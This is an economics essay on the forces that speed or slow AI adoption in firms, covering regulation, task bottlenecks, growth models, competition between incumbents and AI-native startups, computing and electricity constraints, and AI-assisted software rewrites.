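Comparisons between industries do not show that heavy regulation keeps firms from using AI at all. American finance and insurance firms are more than twice as likely to use it as retailers, which face fewer rules. Financial firms do more office work, which suits AI, so they might be even further ahead if they were less regulated. But they can use AI for much of that work without asking a regulator, and a firm that uses it only for such work still counts as an adopter. Rules probably affect how extensively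 firms use AI more than whether they use it, because the rules are strictest for an industry's central decisions, such as how to diagnose a patient or advise a client.

The case that rules matter a great deal is strongest for those uses. Use of plaque software nearly quadrupled in two quarters once payment improved, and Arizona gained legal businesses while Utah lost them. Defenders of regulation can point to the mammogram software, which was approved and reimbursed and spread to three quarters of screenings before Medicare stopped rewarding its use. Stricter evidence requirements at the start would have slowed its spread, and patients would have been better off. Curl and colleagues take a middle position on legal services, objecting less to licensing rules themselves than to their vagueness and variation between states, which discourage even companies that would provide good services.

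### Professional use without formal approval

Professionals sometimes use AI before their institution has approved any product. A doctor might ask a general chatbot about a rare disease, or a lawyer might have one draft a letter. Some of the workers who use AI in firms that have not adopted it are probably doing this.

This informal use has limits. American privacy law requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that handles patient records for it, so a doctor who pastes those records into a personal chatbot account may be breaking the law. The hospital cannot connect the chatbot to its systems or bill an insurer for the chatbot's answer. The professional also remains responsible for the result, as Florida's rule on court documents makes explicit.

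Informal use of AI can spread quickly without changing how an institution works. A radiologist who privately consults a chatbot still has to read and sign every scan, and the hospital cannot plan its staffing around help it does not officially know about.

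## Tasks and supplies that hold back the whole process

Even if AI read every scan instantly, it would not make a radiologist many times more productive. In the 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading scans. Talking to other doctors and carrying out procedures would take as long as before. These are bottleneck tasks: AI does not speed them up, so they limit the speed of the whole process.

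### The limit on overall speed

Suppose AI makes the tasks that take up a share s of working time k times faster. Those tasks now take s/k, the others still take 1 − s, and overall speed rises by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

If s is 0.6 and k is 10, the work goes 2.2 times as fast. The speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − s), which is 2.5 here, however fast the AI becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

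| Share of time AI speeds up (s) | AI 2 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Bottlenecks weaken the incentive to adopt better AI. A firm in the 60% row that already has AI ten times faster than its staff would gain only another 13% from a model ten times faster than that. It would gain 77% by halving the time its other tasks take. Halving that time before it had any AI would have gained it only 25%, so adopting AI gives firms more reason to improve the tasks AI has not sped up.

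The formula also assumes that staff can spend the time they save on the remaining tasks. For the insurer whose AI tool halved drafting time, the formula gives 137 decisions a day, up from 80, but only if everyone can both draft and check. With fixed jobs, the insurer stayed at 80.

Construction has a low limit because so much of the time goes on physical work. If a warehouse takes 10 weeks to design and 50 weeks to build, AI that designs ten times faster cuts the total from 60 weeks to 51. The client has little reason to pay much for that speed. But better drawings might also shorten the build by preventing mistakes on site. The formula doesn't count this because it treats the time for the other tasks as fixed.

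### Weak links in the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole American economy. They treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that production needs all of them and the scarcest holds back the rest.

How much it holds them back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, it does not help at all. At 1 or above, an unlimited amount of one task is enough for unlimited output. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, output is

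Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task. If both are 2, output is 1. An unlimited amount of Y₁ raises output only to 2.

More generally, suppose AI can do an unlimited amount of the tasks that make up a share s of GDP, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. GDP then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table applies this to software, which is about 2% of GDP, and to all work that a person could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at roughly a third. The last column adds the assumption that workers and equipment no longer needed for cognitive work move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there.

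| Elasticity (σ) | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work | Unlimited cognitive work, with freed resources moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +78% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +125% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | +406% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3 and put the gain from unlimited cognitive work at 18%. That figure is too low as a forecast, because it is calculated as if everyone who used to do cognitive work stayed idle. The 78% figure is too high for the first few years, because a former analyst will not immediately wire a building as well as an electrician does.

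The elasticity is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for a related measure, how easily capital replaces labour. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, notes that a single constant number is a simplification because the ways AI and people complement each other will change over time. Firms with years to redesign their products around cheap cognitive work can probably substitute more of it than firms with only months.

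Car manufacturing shows how weak links limit the gains from better machines. Robots took over spot-welding and spray-painting in American car plants, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in the industry improved at least 5.5 percentage points a year faster than workers did. But if manufacturers had automated no further tasks after 1987, the industry would have lost at least 57% of its subsequent growth in total factor productivity, even with the same improvement in machines. Most of the growth came from automating more tasks, because a better welding robot adds little to a plant's productivity when people still do most of the assembly.

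These estimates depend on ChatGPT's answers when Jones and Tonetti asked it which tasks the industry had automated in each period, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half the rate implied by its answers, the machines' advantage in car manufacturing falls from 5.5 points a year to 1.4.

Their model also suggests why early adopters may see little benefit. A firm that replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same saves nothing at first, and gains only as the machine improves. The firm would save money immediately if an AI system were already far cheaper than a worker when it first became good enough to do the job.

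### If AI takes over the remaining tasks

Automating the last tasks speeds up the whole process the most. In the speed-up formula, raising the share of work that AI speeds up from 90% to 99% raises the maximum overall speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, makes the same point about economies, where automating the final tasks adds far more than automating the early ones if tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Small measured gains now therefore don't rule out very large gains later.

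In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve at them, assumed to be 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything, growth accelerates without limit. The timing depends mainly on how quickly machines improve. If they improve at the pace of American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and whether people keep some tasks makes little difference before then. If they improve at the pace of the computer industry, annual growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks remain for people.

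Infinite income obviously means the model omits something, such as land or energy. Critics object more to the slow start. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the paper in which the fastest scenario reached 13% growth by 2040. The blogger thinks automation will come earlier than the paper assumes, and so expects at least 30% by then. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

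Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks people will keep some important tasks for a while. For example, Jones notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. This example may not last, because AI systems already make some choices of that kind. A better example is helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, which Jones and Tonetti expect people to do for at least several decades. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. For instance, laws can require a person to make a decision even when AI would do the task better.

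### Scientific research

Scientists have adopted AI faster than most other workers, so bottlenecks should show up early in their work. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, seven hours is enough for about 18% more work.

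Much of the extra work seems to be piling up before the experiments. About 44% of the scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% of them and shrunk for about 25%.

Checking also uses up some of the saved time. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that saved time checking AI output and 46% spend more than a quarter. Better models may not shorten this work. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that they can help with checking but also produce more material to check, some of it outside the researcher's field.

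The survey is suggestive evidence. Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and many of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI. They had no comparison group, so some bottlenecks may have moved for other reasons, such as tighter laboratory budgets. They also did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, so the backlog could mean that AI is producing bad ideas rather than that laboratories are too slow. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Gamble (2026) that many of the hypotheses seem worth considering.

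Differences between fields support the bottleneck explanation. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, where software can check a proof against formal rules. To check a predicted protein function, a biologist has to make the protein and test it in a living system. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that how much AI speeds up each field will depend on how far it can remove such obstacles to validation. Robots can run some chemistry experiments, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automating work with animals is much harder and that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

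Even without speeding up experiments, AI can increase the number of discoveries by helping scientists choose what to test. A laboratory that can test 20 hypotheses a year, of which 5% are right, makes one discovery a year on average. Having ten times as many hypotheses of the same quality to choose from would not change that. But if AI ranked them well enough that 15% of those tested were right, the laboratory would average three discoveries a year with the same equipment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats this selection as the central problem once reasoning becomes abundant. The speed-up formula omits the benefit of better selection because it measures the number of tests completed, not their value.

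### Contests in which gains cancel

Much advertising is a contest, like a lawsuit, so AI can speed up every task in it without raising total output. Suppose two online shops compete for customers worth $100,000 a year in profit, and each shop's share depends on how effective its adverts are compared with the other's. An AI tool costs $10,000 a year and makes a shop's adverts three times as effective.

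| | Shop A's profit | Shop B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Only A uses AI | $65,000 | $25,000 |
| Both use AI | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Each shop does better with the tool whether or not the other buys it, so both buy it and both end up $10,000 worse off, while customers buy the same goods as before. Bottlenecks weaken the incentive to adopt AI, but contests between rivals strengthen it, so AI can spread quickly through an activity where it adds little.

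This matters for interpreting the surveys, because American firms in the Census supplement used AI most often in sales and marketing. Some of that use still has a net benefit, because an advert can tell people about a product they did not know they wanted, and AI can cut the cost of making the same adverts. Firms that use AI to produce more cheaply may also lose their extra profit to lower prices, but then their customers gain.

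### Computing capacity and electricity

Every firm that adopts AI needs computing capacity, but few have to build it. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI adoption and capital spending among large American companies, and the surge in spending by technology firms came from fewer than six of them. Other firms mostly rent AI, so for them a shortage of computing capacity means higher prices, limits on use or slower service.

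Higher prices would make intensive uses of AI unprofitable first. If AI costs 50 cents per insurance claim and saves $20 of staff time, the insurer will hardly notice if the price doubles. But an agent that works for hours on a $20 job and costs $15 would then lose money. A shortage of computing is therefore more likely to limit how much each firm uses AI than how many firms use it.

Electricity is one of the main constraints on new capacity. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), in its November 2026 outlook, projected that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, mainly because of AI. They used about 485 in 2025, so the projection implies growth of roughly 16% a year. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large AI sites have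 a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, and describes power grids, not chips, as the bottleneck. The IEA also lists shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment, and expects developers not to build every planned site.

These shortages have slowed construction without stopping it. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that the surge came even as bottlenecks tightened. Developers are responding partly by installing their own power supplies and batteries.

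A rough calculation suggests that ordinary chatbot use needs little of this electricity. Suppose a billion workers each send 100 requests a day on 250 days a year, and each request uses one watt-hour. That comes to 25 terawatt-hours a year, or 2.5% of the 2030 projection. If each worker instead ran ten agent jobs a day at one kilowatt-hour each, the total would be 2,500 terawatt-hours, two and a half times what the IEA expects all data centres to use. The energy figures are assumptions, and more efficient chips would reduce both totals. Still, supplies could be ample for today's typical adopter but far too small for an economy that relies on agents.

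Shortages now probably slow the training of larger models more than they slow adoption. Training the largest models requires huge numbers of closely connected chips, and the sites big enough to hold them are the hardest to connect to a grid. AI companies can answer customers' requests from many smaller sites, and they can move chips from training to paying customers when demand rises. Most firms still use AI for a small part of their work, which takes little computing. Use inside large firms was also growing quickly in early 2026. This evidence is indirect because AI companies do not fully disclose how they divide their computing between training and customers, or how much demand they turn away.

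Slower training would also delay later adoption. Yu and colleagues argue that many tasks require larger models and more data to reach the necessary accuracy, and that firms that cannot afford to build their own systems must wait until general-purpose ones are accurate enough. An electricity shortage that delays those models by a year could delay adoption at these firms by about as long.

Adoption in turn affects the supply of computing. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* explains that data centres have become too expensive for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so construction depends on what investors expect to earn from AI. If firms take too long to find profitable uses for AI, investors may stop paying for capacity those firms would have needed later.

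## Competition, new firms and early adopters

An industry can change faster than its typical firm. Suppose 100 haulage companies each have 1% of the market, and ten of them rebuild their work around AI. If those ten grow 20% a year relative to the rest, they will hold 41% of the market after ten years, even if the other 90 never change. Their share follows the contagion equation, although no firm has learned from another. The slope b is the difference in growth rates, about 0.18 here, so going from 10% to 90% of the market takes 24 years.

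Competition can also force the other 90 to change. Suppose moving a load costs $100 and customers pay $105. A company whose managers keep putting off AI can survive on the $5 profit. If the adopters cut their costs to $90 and the price falls to $97, that company loses $3 on every load and has to adopt AI or close, and either outcome reduces the number of loads moved by the old methods.

New companies can also enter the industry with AI built into their work from the start. Economists have long debated whether entrants have more reason to use a new technology than incumbents, the firms already in the industry.

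### Why an incumbent may gain less

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, considered a monopolist whose market nobody else can enter. If its profit is P now and would be P′ after a major cost-saving invention, the monopolist gains only P′ − P from the invention, because the new profit replaces the old one. An outside inventor who licensed the same invention to a competitive industry could earn all of P′.

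Suppose an insurer earns $10 million a year and would earn $12 million if it rebuilt its work around AI. The insurer would gain $2 million a year, while an outsider who could take over the whole market would gain $12 million. If rebuilding costs the equivalent of $5 million a year, only the outsider would do it.

The conclusion can reverse if the incumbent faces potential rivals. Clement's *What spurs innovation?* describes a 1982 reply to Arrow by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery. Suppose a successful entrant would earn $4 million a year and leave the insurer with $3 million. The insurer would pay up to $9 million a year to keep its market to itself, more than twice what the entrant would pay to get in. But this argument holds only if the insurer can keep the entrant out by acquiring the invention, for instance through a patent. An insurer that adopts AI first cannot stop an entrant from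 renting the same model.

The disruption of switching systems gives profitable incumbents another reason to wait, as Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2008) argue in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*. If a firm loses 1,000 sales while changing systems, a monopolist that makes $200 on each sale loses $200,000, while a firm in a competitive market that makes $20 on each loses $20,000. Clement reports that disruptions overturn Gilbert and Newbery's result only when they are large. Rebuilding a claims department is probably a large disruption, unlike buying chatbot subscriptions.

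Arrow's argument also applies better to cheaper ways of providing an existing service than to new services. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have the stronger incentive to introduce a new product, depending on the new product's quality and who sells the old one.

### Changes that established routines hide

Even an incumbent with good reason to change may not see what has to change. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguish knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how they fit together. Once an industry settles on a design, engineers stop discussing how the parts fit. That knowledge remains in their habits, such as which teams meet, what information they ignore and which solutions they try first. These habits save time as long as the parts keep fitting together the same way.

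In the 1970s, for example, one carmaker used its usual methods to design a bonnet in a new steel that was thinner and lighter. In tests the bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations. Those methods had worked with ordinary steel, but nobody knew quite why.

Xerox invented the core technology of plain-paper copiers and had enormous experience with them. In the mid-1970s, competitors introduced much smaller copiers that used little new science. Xerox took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share.

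Henderson and Clark's main evidence comes from the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. They collected data on every product development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than 100 people. How the components fitted together changed substantially four times, and each time a new entrant took the lead. But they chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of the problem, so their evidence does not show how often incumbents fail in general. They argue that improvements to individual components tend to strengthen incumbents.

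The theory concerns manufactured products, but it can be extended to office work. An insurer that gives its clerks an AI drafting tool has improved one component, which its existing departments can handle. If the best use of AI is instead to settle simple claims in one step, with no separate checking, the insurer will not learn this from its monthly report on drafting speed. A new firm with no drafting department would not judge AI by that measure.

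### Startups built around AI

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) examines companies whose founders built them around AI. It compares AI startups with others in the same industry that started at about the same time. One sample contains nearly 2,900 startups that Y Combinator, an American startup investor, funded between 2020 and 2024, and the other contains tens of thousands of venture-backed companies. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* gives some of the detailed results.

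| Measure | AI startups compared with others |
|---|---|
| Employees, Y Combinator sample | 25% fewer |
| Employees, wider sample | 12% fewer |
| Engineers' share of staff | 13% higher |
| Managers' share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Entry-level workers' share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Valuation per employee, wider sample | 76% higher |

Before adjusting for industry and age, the Y Combinator AI startups had about 13 employees on average and the others had 42. Those two factors explain most of the gap.

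Startups that built AI into their products had about ten fewer staff than comparable companies. Startups that used AI internally, judging by job advertisements that named tools such as the coding assistant Cursor, were no smaller once Kim and Koning controlled for other differences. This fits Henderson and Clark's account, since adding a tool to existing work leaves the organisation much as it was.

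The valuations are weaker evidence that these companies are more productive. If AI startups had the same total valuations with 12% fewer staff, their valuation per employee would be only about 14% higher. Most of the 76% difference must come from higher total valuations, which may reflect investors' enthusiasm for AI as well as better businesses. Kim and Koning present their results as correlations.

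The study also does not measure whether AI startups take customers from incumbents. Some startups help incumbents adopt AI instead. FazeShift, one of the study's examples, has a team of ten that handles invoicing and collections for other companies. A conventional supplier would need many more people to do the same work.

AI may make it easier to start such companies. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) argues that AI lowers barriers most for small firms, because a few founders can use it instead of hiring experts in software, marketing or law. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* (2026) reports that venture capitalists are backing more companies with smaller investments. But Castellacci expects imitation to hurt small firms most, because the AI applications they can afford are the easiest to copy.

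### What incumbents have that entrants lack

An established insurer has customers, decades of claims data, capital and a licence, all of which an entrant with better software still has to obtain. Choo traces the general argument to David Teece, who pointed out in 1986 that an inventor may earn little from an invention if other firms control the manufacturing, marketing and distribution it needs.

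Incumbents can also keep the people an entrant would want to hire. Choo describes a study in which firms affected by a change related to patent eligibility increased their monthly net hiring of researchers by 0.31 percentage points, mainly because fewer researchers left. The firms may have wanted to keep these researchers from competitors, but they may also have had good projects for them.

The best evidence that AI favoured large firms comes from the years before ChatGPT. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used employees' CVs to measure how many AI specialists American public companies outside the technology sector had. Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation larger increase in a company's share of AI workers was associated with an additional 19.5% growth in sales and 18.1% growth in employment. The gains appeared after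 two to three years and were much larger among firms that were already large.

Babina and colleagues tested whether the link between AI hiring and growth arose simply because successful companies hire more AI specialists. They compared companies by how much they had recruited in the past from universities that later produced many AI graduates. The AI hiring predicted by these old connections was also followed by faster growth. The companies grew by creating new products, with no measurable gain in productivity.

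Total sales also rose faster in industries that invested more in AI, so these companies did not grow only by taking customers from one another. The largest firm's market share rose by about 1.4 percentage points more in those industries, though this estimate is only marginally significant. An extra 19.5% in sales over eight years is a growth advantage of about 2.2% a year. At that rate, adopters would need about 200 years to go from 10% to 90% of a market.

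Size may be less of an advantage with today's AI. In the 2010s, large firms had the data and could hire the scarce specialists needed to build their own systems. A small firm can now rent a model that works without its own data or specialists, but renting a model does not give it a large firm's customers or licence.

### How fast entrants can replace incumbents

Suppose incumbents organised the old way continuously lose a share h of their remaining market each year to new kinds of firm. After t years, the new firms hold

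1 − e⁻ʰᵗ

of the industry. If h is 5%, they hold about 39% after ten years.

| Annual loss of remaining share (h) | New firms' share after 5 years | After 10 years | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 69 |
| 5% | 22% | 39% | 14 |
| 10% | 39% | 63% | 7 |
| 20% | 63% | 86% | 3.5 |

Assuming a constant loss probably overstates losses in the early years, because new firms start small. If they begin with 1% of the market and grow 40% a year relative to incumbents, they have 5% after five years, 23% after ten and 61% after fifteen.

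How fast incumbents lose customers depends on how often customers reconsider their supplier and what share of them then switch. If business customers sign five-year contracts, about 20% come up for renewal each year, and if a quarter of those switch, incumbents lose about 5% of their customers a year. If contracts lasted one year and the same share switched at renewal, incumbents would lose 25% a year.

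Lower prices also raise the rate at which customers switch to new firms. Suppose a customer pays an accountant $1,000 a year, and switching would take $500 worth of time. If a new firm charges $800 a year, the customer needs two and a half years to recoup the value of that time, but only one year if it charges $500. New firms also need enough money and staff to serve everyone who wants to switch, and customers need to be able to take their records with them.

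Few of these conditions hold for hospitals. A new hospital needs buildings, licensed staff and agreements with insurers, and emergency patients don't compare prices. Tax offices have no competitors, and nobody can start one. Electricity customers usually have only one set of wires to their homes, so a new firm can't replace the company that runs them. Firms can compete to generate power, but Clement cites a study in which American efforts to replace regulated electricity monopolies with more market-based arrangements brought only modest gains in efficiency.

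In such places the existing organisations have to change. If they reorganise at rate a, the old way of working shrinks at rate h + a. A hospital sector with h at 1% and a at 10% would be 67% reorganised after ten years, compared with 10% if it relied on new hospitals alone.

### Leading and lagging firms

Heavy users of AI are moving further ahead of ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks the company's business customers each month by output tokens per active user. In June 2026 the top tenth produced 8.3 times as many per user as firms in the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January. The ratio was highest in information and technology, at 11.7, and lowest in manufacturing, at 5.3.

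Part of the change comes from how OpenAI measures it. The company ranks firms again every month, so the top tenth includes firms that happened to have a busy month. Coding agents also use many more tokens than chatbots, so a firm could move up the ranking by giving agents to one software team.

Chatterji and colleagues found no meaningful link between public companies' productivity, measured by revenue per employee, and how intensively they used ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, notes that the revenue figures predate adoption, so they cannot show whether heavy use later increased productivity.

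Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, expects lagging firms to follow. He says in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards* (Capelouto, 2026) that laggards caught up in earlier upheavals, such as the internet, once the gains were proven.

*The Best versus the Rest*, a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is less reassuring. It found that the most productive firms kept improving while others fell further behind. Overall productivity did worse in industries where the gap widened most, so the leaders' success cannot fully explain the widening. The gap also grew much more where governments had done least to open markets to competition, which suggests that protected firms can survive without catching up.

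Lagging firms may also be unable to use the same technology as leading firms. *Frontier firms, technology diffusion and public policy* suggests that the most advanced technologies reach lagging firms only after someone has adapted the technology. *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants* found that the least productive 40% of firms caught up more slowly in industries that rely heavily on digital technology and skills. All three OECD studies predate ChatGPT, which needs less adaptation than most earlier business software.

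A small group of adopters can raise average productivity while other firms become less productive. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, studied 2,600 American public companies with patents between 2011 and 2021. They estimate that AI raised total factor productivity by 8.87% at companies that adopted it, lowered it by 0.7% at the others and raised it by 0.61% overall. If the overall figure is a simple weighted average, adopters account for about 14% of the weight. Babina and colleagues found no productivity gain among public companies over a similar period, so the size of the adopters' advantage remains uncertain.

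### Whether the most aggressive adopters set the pace

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. The paper replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had pointed to cautious users such as hospitals. It accepts that even the most aggressive hospital is still careful, but says that doctors have not waited for their hospitals, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI laboratories, governments and militaries to matter most as adopters.

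AI could have a large overall influence even if most industries adopt it slowly. For example, a military that used AI to plan operations much faster could change the balance of power while shops and hospitals worked as before. Militaries compete with foreign rivals, and a government that fears falling behind may accept risks that a hospital would not. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, though contracts do not show how much the armed forces use AI.

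The AI Futures Project also expects laboratories to use AI to build far more capable AI, which could then remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. If that happens, today's slow adopters are a poor guide to the speed of later adoption. But this part of the argument depends on a forecast about AI research that the current behaviour of aggressive adopters does not establish.

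Adoption across industries is an average, so a few extreme users have little effect on it. If organisations with 1% of a country's jobs handed all their work to AI, the share of work done by AI would rise by at most one percentage point. To have a larger effect, they would have to take other firms' customers, force those firms to adopt AI, or sell them something they can use. A software company that adopts AI aggressively may do all three, but a hospital that does so puts little pressure on a hospital 500 miles away.

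Doctors' informal use of ChatGPT can spread without hospitals reorganising their work. The AI Futures Project accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where firms need robots or have to refit factories. It expects AI to help overcome these barriers by supplying ideas and dealing with bureaucracy. Its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor about industrial adoption is therefore largely about how much AI can help.

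## Whether AI can speed its own adoption

People had to rearrange factories to use electric motors, and in the 1990s they had to write the programs that buyers of client/server systems needed. A language model can do some of the work of its own adoption. It can write code that connects it to a firm's other software, answer employees' questions about how to use it, and draft the documents a regulator asks for. How much this speeds up adoption depends on how much of the delay comes from work the model can do.

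### Which delays AI can shorten

The table gives invented times for an insurer that wants AI to settle claims and a hospital that wants AI to help with diagnoses. It assumes that each step has to wait for the one before, and that AI makes software work and paperwork ten times faster and halves training time.

| Months needed | Insurer, without AI's help | Insurer, with it | Hospital, without AI's help | Hospital, with it |
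|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting software and data | 8 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Paperwork | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Training staff | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Outside approval | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Trial on real cases | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 29 | 17.2 |

The insurer now waits only a third as long to start, but the hospital still waits more than half as long as before. Adoption also has bottleneck tasks, so even a model that did all the software work and paperwork instantly would save the hospital only another 1.2 months.

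Even the software step involves other people. An agent might write the code to connect to a payment system in an afternoon, but the company that runs the system has to grant access. If that company sells its own AI product, it has a reason to refuse or to charge a high price.

AI can help with training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers asked coding agents instead, and one team stopped holding sessions. But users still have to practise for themselves, because it takes several attempts at a task to learn which parts to hand over to an agent.

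If AI makes applications cheaper to prepare, the delay may simply move to the regulator. Suppose an agency can decide 100 applications a month and AI raises the number it receives from 100 to 120. After a year, the backlog is 240 applications, which adds 2.4 months to a new applicant's wait. The agency could use AI to read applications faster if the law allows it, but AI can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

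### Rewriting old software

Many firms run on old programs that few people understand, which makes it hard to connect anything new to them. Replacing such a program used to be slow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical case, in which a team expects to need nine months but finds after nine months that it has about six to go. Meanwhile, colleagues have added features to the old program that the team must also add to the new one.

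If every month adds two thirds of a month's work in this way, the remaining work shrinks from nine months to six, then four, and the project takes 27 months in all. If AI makes the rewriting k times faster, the time in months is

T = 9/(k − 2/3).

With k at 10, the rewrite takes about one month. Rewriting ten times faster therefore shortens the project about 28-fold, because the old program has less time to change. The gain is smaller if programmers also use AI to add features to the old program faster.

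*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a project in detail. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. It suffered from crashes and memory leaks that another language, Rust, largely prevents. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, Anthropic's model, and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. At least two copies checked each piece of code for faults without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.

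The new code passed all of Bun's tests and replaced the old code after 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that was not yet on sale.

The tests made this possible. They ran more than a million checks on each type of computer, and they worked on both versions of Bun because its developers had written them in a separate language from either version. But the rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. In one case, Claude had left in a placeholder number that cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests missed this fault because none of them exceeded the new limit, although some real projects did.

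On 8 July, 55 days after Sumner merged the code, the new version was still available only as a preview, although Anthropic's own coding tool had used it since June. Sumner estimated that the work would have taken people a year, and writing the code took one thirty-third of that time. If the year would also have included testing before release, the speedup as of July was less than sixfold.

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, moved more slowly in rewriting the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Toub did most of the work with a team's support, and the project produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. The AI use cost around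 $120,000, and Toub spent three weeks of his own time. He estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two before agents, which makes the project roughly three to seven times faster. GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the rewrite.

In both cases, the estimate of how long people would have taken comes from the engineer who led the project. But AI's more important effect may be on which projects firms attempt. Sumner says the realistic alternative to using AI was to keep the old code and fix its faults indefinitely. In terms of the threshold model, AI cut the cost of the rewrite below its value, so a project that would otherwise never have happened went ahead.

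### How far these results carry over

Engineer's Codex argues that agents are well suited to rewriting software because the old program serves as a specification. A new product is harder because its developers often have to find out by trial and error what it should do. Agents can still write one. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project that started with no human-written code, in which three engineers directed agents that wrote about a million lines in five months. But the number of lines does not measure how well the product serves its users.

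An insurer could create its own test of a rewrite by running 100,000 past claims through the old and new programs and comparing the payments. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour, such as an undocumented special rule for one group of policies. Bun's team could fix faults in the next release, but an insurer that had paid thousands of wrong amounts would also have to find the affected customers and perhaps answer to a regulator.

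Banks have the skills to translate software with AI. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes how engineers at JPMorgan Chase used a language model to translate Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. The engineers used public benchmarks to find out what still needed improving. Such benchmarks already existed for Codex, so the project is weak evidence about how quickly a bank could replace the software that holds its customers' accounts.

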